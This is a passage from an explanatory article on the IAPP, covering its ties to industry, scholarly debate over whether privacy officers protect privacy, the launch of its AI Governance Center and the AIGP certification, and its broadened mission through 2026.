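The 2023 return shows no payments to outside lobbyists, which is consistent with the policy but does not cover work by the IAPP's own staff. The policy also helps the IAPP commercially, because regulators can speak at its conferences without seeming to endorse an industry campaign, and companies will pay to hear them.

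An organization can be neutral about what a law should contain and still have a strong interest in having more laws. Hughes told Business NH Magazine that a national American privacy law would be "a massive catalyst for growth and change" and would bring the IAPP significant growth. He projected that the world would need 1.5 million to 2.5 million privacy professionals within five to ten years. Either a strict or a weak law could create that demand if it was complicated enough to need specialists.

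The IAPP's board members come mostly from the organisations that such laws regulate. They include privacy officers from Google and Volkswagen, a lawyer from OpenAI, and partners in large law firms. Former regulators have also served, among them Jennifer Stoddart, once Canada's privacy commissioner, and Peter Hustinx, once the EU's data protection supervisor. This means that the association represents people whose employers pay them to manage the law, though it does not show that the IAPP favours companies in its publications. Its critics mainly question what these people's work achieves.

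### Whether privacy professionals protect privacy

In slides from 2003, Schiavone, a board member, explained the job of chief privacy officer to newcomers. He wanted the officer to rank alongside senior managers, control a budget and take part in every decision about personal information. He listed "hackers & the marketing dept" among the threats to a company's data. But he also presented privacy as a way to avoid lawsuits, told officers to document compliance, and advised them, "If you have a lousy policy, say it proudly." This was sound legal advice at the time, because a company that openly promised very little had few commitments it could break.

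For their 2011 paper *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders. The officers said that following rules was only part of the job. They also tried to work out what customers would expect a company to do with their data, and they had a say in its strategy. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this wider role partly to the FTC, whose broad and shifting idea of deception forced companies to think ahead, and partly to breach laws and to the profession, through which officers shared methods. A later book extended the interviews to Germany, France, Spain and Britain.

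In *The Triumph of the Privacy Profession*, Solove introduced an interview with the two researchers by recalling that the profession had started from nothing. Solove, a law professor, founded a company that sells privacy training, so he had some stake in the profession's success. Mulligan also had a link to the IAPP. She contributed to *A Call for Agility*, where she said that the most strategic and senior privacy officers tended to work for American organisations.

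The larger problem with the study is that it covered officers with a reputation as leaders, who are likely to be better than average and were describing their own work. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman, another law professor, used interviews with engineers, designers and lawyers at technology companies to test how far the officers' ideas had spread inside companies. Many of the people who built the products thought of privacy as giving users a notice or keeping data secure, and they often had little contact with the privacy office.

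Waldman went further in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), based on research among privacy professionals, lawyers and the companies that sell them software. He argued that written policies, assessments and training records were taking the place of actual protection. He borrowed the explanation from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who had studied how employers responded to civil rights law. A vague law leaves companies to decide what counts as compliance. They create offices and paperwork, and in time regulators and courts accept these as proof that the company has obeyed, whether or not they protect the people the law was meant to help.

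Both sets of findings could be true of the same company. Its chief privacy officer might think hard about customers' expectations while its engineers collect whatever the product seems to need. Waldman's interviews are the better test of the profession's effect, because they include people privacy officers are supposed to influence. But he did not interview a representative sample either, and neither study measured outcomes, for example by comparing how much data similar products collected with and without a strong privacy office. Waldman's evidence shows that symbolic compliance happens, but not how common it is.

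Hughes and Waldman seem furthest apart on privacy software. In the Computerworld interview, Hughes said that companies could no longer rely on e-mail and spreadsheets to manage compliance. To show how fast the field was expanding, he pointed to the IAPP's directory of privacy technology vendors, which had grown from 36 companies in January 2017 to 192 by September 2018. Waldman saw the same vendors as part of the problem. He argued that when a company buys a tool that produces its assessments and records, the engineers who write the software decide in practice what the law requires, and they may reduce it to the parts that are easy to automate.

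## Extending the IAPP to AI governance

On 10 May 2023 the IAPP (2023) opened an AI Governance Center to train and certify people who oversee how an organisation builds, buys and uses artificial intelligence. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. In a letter the IAPP published that day, Hughes told privacy professionals that its board had approved the Center unanimously and that many of his readers were already doing this work. He cited a 2023 survey by the IAPP and the consultancy FTI, in which more than half of the respondents designing AI governance were building it on a privacy programme, and more than 40% were using their existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk.

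The Center started with 17 advisers. Five were chief privacy officers, including those of Microsoft, Google and IBM, and the others came mainly from law firms, universities and government. It planned a weekly newsletter, an annual conference (the first in Boston that November), a course and an exam.

### Hughes's case for a new profession

Hughes set out his reasons more fully later in 2023 in an article, the IAPP's *The time to professionalize AI governance is now*. Taken together with the letter, his argument runs roughly as follows:

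1. Rules for AI achieve little unless people inside organisations put them into practice.
2. Organisations will soon need hundreds of thousands of these people, and there are far too few.
3. People who work in privacy, cybersecurity, risk management and compliance have many of the skills and can retrain quickly, but they can fill only part of the gap.
4. The privacy profession grew too slowly to meet the demand that new laws created, and organisations fell behind on compliance as a result.
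5. Training, credentials and common standards for AI governance should therefore come now, before the laws take effect.

He had made the first point more bluntly to Tech Brew (2023) that May, saying that frameworks and research centres were essential, "but none of it means anything if there aren't people inside organizations" to do the work.

Hughes based his fourth point on his experience at the IAPP. He wrote that the privacy field was already growing quickly ten years earlier, but that the association was unprepared for the demand that followed when regulators began requiring organisations to designate qualified people. He estimated that the world still needed tens of thousands more privacy professionals. He thought earlier investment in the profession would have narrowed this gap and spared organisations years of catching up with the GDPR.

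Hughes also listed what a profession needs: specialist knowledge, credentials, recognition by regulators, and a code of ethics like those of law and medicine. The IAPP sells the first two, so he was recommending his own association's products. That is a reason to check his numbers, though it does not make his argument wrong. When the IAPP released its AI governance course in 2023, he said the world needed "tens of thousands" of these professionals. In the article he said hundreds of thousands, and he did not explain how he reached either figure.

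### How far the comparison with privacy holds

Privacy work and AI governance are most alike in their daily tasks. If a company wants to buy software that ranks job applicants, its privacy officer already knows how to find out what information the software uses, assess the risks before it is used, negotiate the supplier's contract and record who is responsible. Overseeing AI involves the same steps, so a company that already has a process for them would waste money by building a second one.

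But the company also needs to know whether the software ranks women below equally qualified men, and whether its rankings predict who will do the job well. Someone has to test the software to find out, and a privacy lawyer may not know how. Hughes allowed for this when he called existing professionals "only a partial solution".

Hughes attributed the early growth of the privacy profession partly to decades of agreement on common principles. He wrote that ethical principles for AI were "proliferating", which suggests that people had not yet settled on one set in 2023.

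The other condition was a legal duty to appoint someone, like the GDPR's rule on data protection officers. Hughes's examples for AI were weaker. One was a US executive order that applied only to federal agencies, and another was a proposed Canadian code of practice. The third, the draft EU AI Act, would have required competent people to oversee high-risk systems. A company could meet that requirement by training the managers who already use the system, without hiring an AI governance officer. Demand for AI governance professionals may therefore never jump as it did for privacy professionals around 2018.

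His history also raises a problem for his advice to start early. If employers hired privacy staff in large numbers only when regulators made them, training more people beforehand might have left qualified people without jobs. Thousands of people bought the IAPP's AI governance training before most of the AI Act's duties applied, which is some evidence against this worry. But they may have bought it to improve their job prospects, and the sales don't show how many of them were hired for AI governance work.

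### The AIGP

The IAPP's credential in the field is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). The association published the first syllabus in June 2023 (eDiscovery Today, *AI Governance Professional Body of Knowledge Released by IAPP*, 2023). The training team then built the course in 17 weeks, while other IAPP courses typically take about a year. To save time, it brought specialists to the association's headquarters to record video lessons. Brenda Leong, a lawyer on the Center's advisory board, reviewed the lessons.

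The IAPP (2024) announced the exam on 5 March 2024. Candidates could first take it on 4 April at the association's Global Privacy Summit, for $649 (members) or $799 (non-members).

The exam has 100 questions and lasts two and three-quarter hours. Candidates need 300 points out of 500 to pass, according to Training Camp's *What Is AIGP*, a guide by a company that sells exam preparation. They need no earlier qualification. The syllabus has four parts:

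- **Foundations:** what AI governance is, the principles of responsible AI, and policies for each stage of a system's life.
- **Laws and standards:** the EU AI Act, privacy law, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and international standards for AI.
- **Development:** impact assessments, control of the data used to build a system, and the decision to release it.
- **Deployment and use:** whether to adopt a system, what to agree with the supplier, how to monitor it and who answers for it.

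The IAPP has reported training sales for the AIGP but does not seem to have published how many people hold it. More than 4,000 people had signed up for the training by March 2024, before anyone could take the exam. The IAPP sold its 10,000th course that October, according to its *AI governance professionals* (2024). White's *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* reports a total of 100,000 certifications, but that figure covers all the IAPP's credentials.

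Tech Jacks Solutions' *IAPP AIGP Certification*, a 2026 careers guide, puts the number of AIGP holders at about 4,000 without citing a source. This figure is probably a mistake. It matches the sign-ups from March 2024, so someone may have confused people who registered for training with people who passed the exam. The sales figures don't show how many people passed either, since some buyers never take the exam.

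### Objections to the credential

The IAPP wrote its first AI governance syllabus while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, which raises the concern that it began certifying people before the field had settled. When the syllabus was released, Doug Forman, the IAPP's certification director, said the association expected changes and would review the document every six months. The IAPP also decided against a printed textbook at first because the field was moving too fast.

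In February 2025 the IAPP cut the syllabus from seven parts to four, a change described in its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. A year later it added new AI laws and agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to Udemy's preparation course *AI Governance Professional AIGP 2025*. By August 2026 the IAPP had started selling a textbook.

These revisions keep the exam current for new candidates, but someone who passed in April 2024 answered no questions on the later material and does not have to take the exam again. Holders must meet the same continuing education requirement as CIPP holders, which keeps them current only if they choose to spend the hours on what has changed.

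The IAPP also tested people for the job well before describing it in detail. It published its AI Governance Skills Framework on 30 September 2026, more than two years after the first exam. Ashley Casovan, who runs the AI Governance Center, introduced it in *AI Governance Skills Framework* with basic questions, such as who these professionals are and whether every organisation needs an AI governance manager. The framework separates the executives who are accountable for AI from the various specialists who work under them, and a single entry-level exam can hardly fit all these roles equally well.

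Another objection concerns what the exam measures. James Kavanagh, who runs a career site for the field, wrote that the AIGP tests foundational knowledge and is a useful starting point from which to build "real capability and skill". His *The biggest risk in AI governance* puts the foundations at about 17 to 21% of the marks, and development and deployment together at more than half. That leaves less than a third for laws and standards, which partly answers the common suspicion that the exam is mainly about law.

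But the parts on development and deployment mostly cover how to manage a project, for example when to require an impact assessment. A candidate can pass without ever having tested a model. The IAPP has described the credential inconsistently. In a 2024 press release, it said that the AIGP shows a person "can ensure safety and trust" in AI. Its *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) says that the credential shows "a fundamental understanding", which is a much better description of what a written exam can establish.

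The AIGP also lacked the outside accreditation that the IAPP's main privacy exams have, at least when Training Camp wrote *IAPP AIGP Certification*, probably in 2025. Training Camp attributed this to the programme's age rather than its rigour, and said it had not noticeably affected employers' recognition of the credential. This is plausible for a new exam, but Training Camp earns money from people who take it.

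ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, offers a rival credential called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). It is open only to people who already hold an active qualification as an information systems auditor, an internal auditor or a public accountant. The AIGP is open to lawyers, engineers and recent graduates, which suits Hughes's aim of training large numbers of people quickly, but employers learn less from it about what the holder has done before. An AIGP holder would help to set up a company's controls on AI, and an AAIA holder would check whether they work.

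### Who does the work

The IAPP's surveys suggest that organizations have often given AI governance to people who already had another job. In its *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2024*, quoted on the blog prasunc (2024), 69% of the chief privacy officers surveyed had taken on extra responsibility for AI governance. These officers do not necessarily lead the work, because a company's lawyers, engineers and security staff may have taken on duties too.

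A later survey report, the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), found that 77% of organisations, and over 85% of those that used AI, were working on AI governance. The functions it lists include privacy, law, security, information technology, ethics, product development and audit. The IAPP produced it with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

The evidence of a shortage is more modest than Hughes's language. In 2023 data cited in the IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, only 33% of respondents named a lack of training and certification as a key challenge, and 31% named a complete lack of qualified people. The IAPP often surveys its own members, as it did with a 43-question survey in spring 2023, so its results may overstate the role of privacy staff.

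Omer Tene, a privacy lawyer and friend of Hughes, suggested on LinkedIn that AI and privacy should perhaps mingle less than Hughes wanted. Klein suspected that Tene was partly playing devil's advocate, and replied that by 2025 the fields had undoubtedly become intertwined. The surveys support Klein, but they don't show whether the fields should have become intertwined, which was Tene's question. Companies may have given AI to the privacy office simply because that office already existed.

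In *The Case for Treating AI Governance as a Standalone Imperative* (2026), Anthony SchianodiCola and May Sethaphanich argued that organisations need dedicated AI governance. SchianodiCola works for Credo AI, which benefits if companies buy separate AI governance tools, and Sethaphanich is a lawyer for AI governance at McDonald's. Their position fits Hughes's claim that AI governance is a profession in its own right, but it is harder to reconcile with his plan to staff the profession largely from privacy and similar fields.

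### Beyond privacy, 2024 to 2026

On 23 September 2024, Hughes announced at an IAPP conference that the association had broadened its mission. The mission had been to define, promote and improve the privacy profession, and it now covered "the professions of privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility". The association also replaced its full name with its initials and opened a Cybersecurity Law Center under Jim Dempsey, a specialist in cybersecurity and privacy law (IAPP, 2024).

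The IAPP justified the change with its 2024 governance report, which described the overlaps, gaps and conflicts between digital laws as "digital entropy". For example, a stolen customer database can raise questions under both privacy and security law. A company whose privacy and security teams work separately may answer them twice or miss some. Hughes said the new center recognised "the strong link between privacy and data security". The announcement used a vaguer term, "digital responsibility", to cover privacy, AI governance, cybersecurity law and "other areas", which leaves the IAPP free to add more.

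Hughes presented the report to local chapters from New York in July 2024 to Chicago in March 2025, according to his profile on the IAPP's website. When the IAPP announced its 2025 board, he said the association had seen "significant growth and development over the past year", during which it had broadened its mission and opened the cybersecurity center.

In February 2026 the IAPP added three directors. They included Jessica Lee, OpenAI's head of privacy legal, and Stephan Geering, who was responsible for both privacy and "trustworthy AI" at the education technology company Anthology. The outgoing chair, Caroline Louveaux, was Mastercard's chief privacy and data responsibility officer when she became chair in 2025. A year later, her title also included AI. Hughes said the directors brought expertise in "privacy, AI governance, cybersecurity law and digital responsibility".

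The association's main conference also changed that spring. The Global Privacy Summit became the Global Summit, and MLex's *IAPP Global Summit 2026* (2026) noted that privacy was no longer the only subject in the event's title. In *AI governance has officially been woven into the IAPP Global Summit*, Casovan wrote that AI no longer seemed like an addition to a privacy conference. Panels that once introduced the EU AI Act now offered practical examples and frameworks.

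Hughes was still president and chief executive on 4 May 2026, when the IAPP (2026) hired Dylan Gilbert from NIST as senior fellow for privacy engineering. He said that the "rapid evolution of digital governance domains" was changing how trust is built. Gilbert had led NIST's privacy engineering programme, and his job is to expand the association's work on the technical side of privacy and AI, which the AIGP covers least. The IAPP does not seem to have announced a successor to Hughes since the appointment.

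By October 2026 the IAPP had also started a Legal AI Initiative, with 15 advisers from law firms, universities and companies such as Meta, Oracle and Bank of America. The IAPP's *AI in Legal Services Advisory Board* describes its purpose as meeting the needs of legal professionals as AI changes how they work. The AI Governance Center had been for people who oversee AI for an organisation, but the new initiative also covers lawyers who use AI in their own practice, whether or not their work involves privacy.
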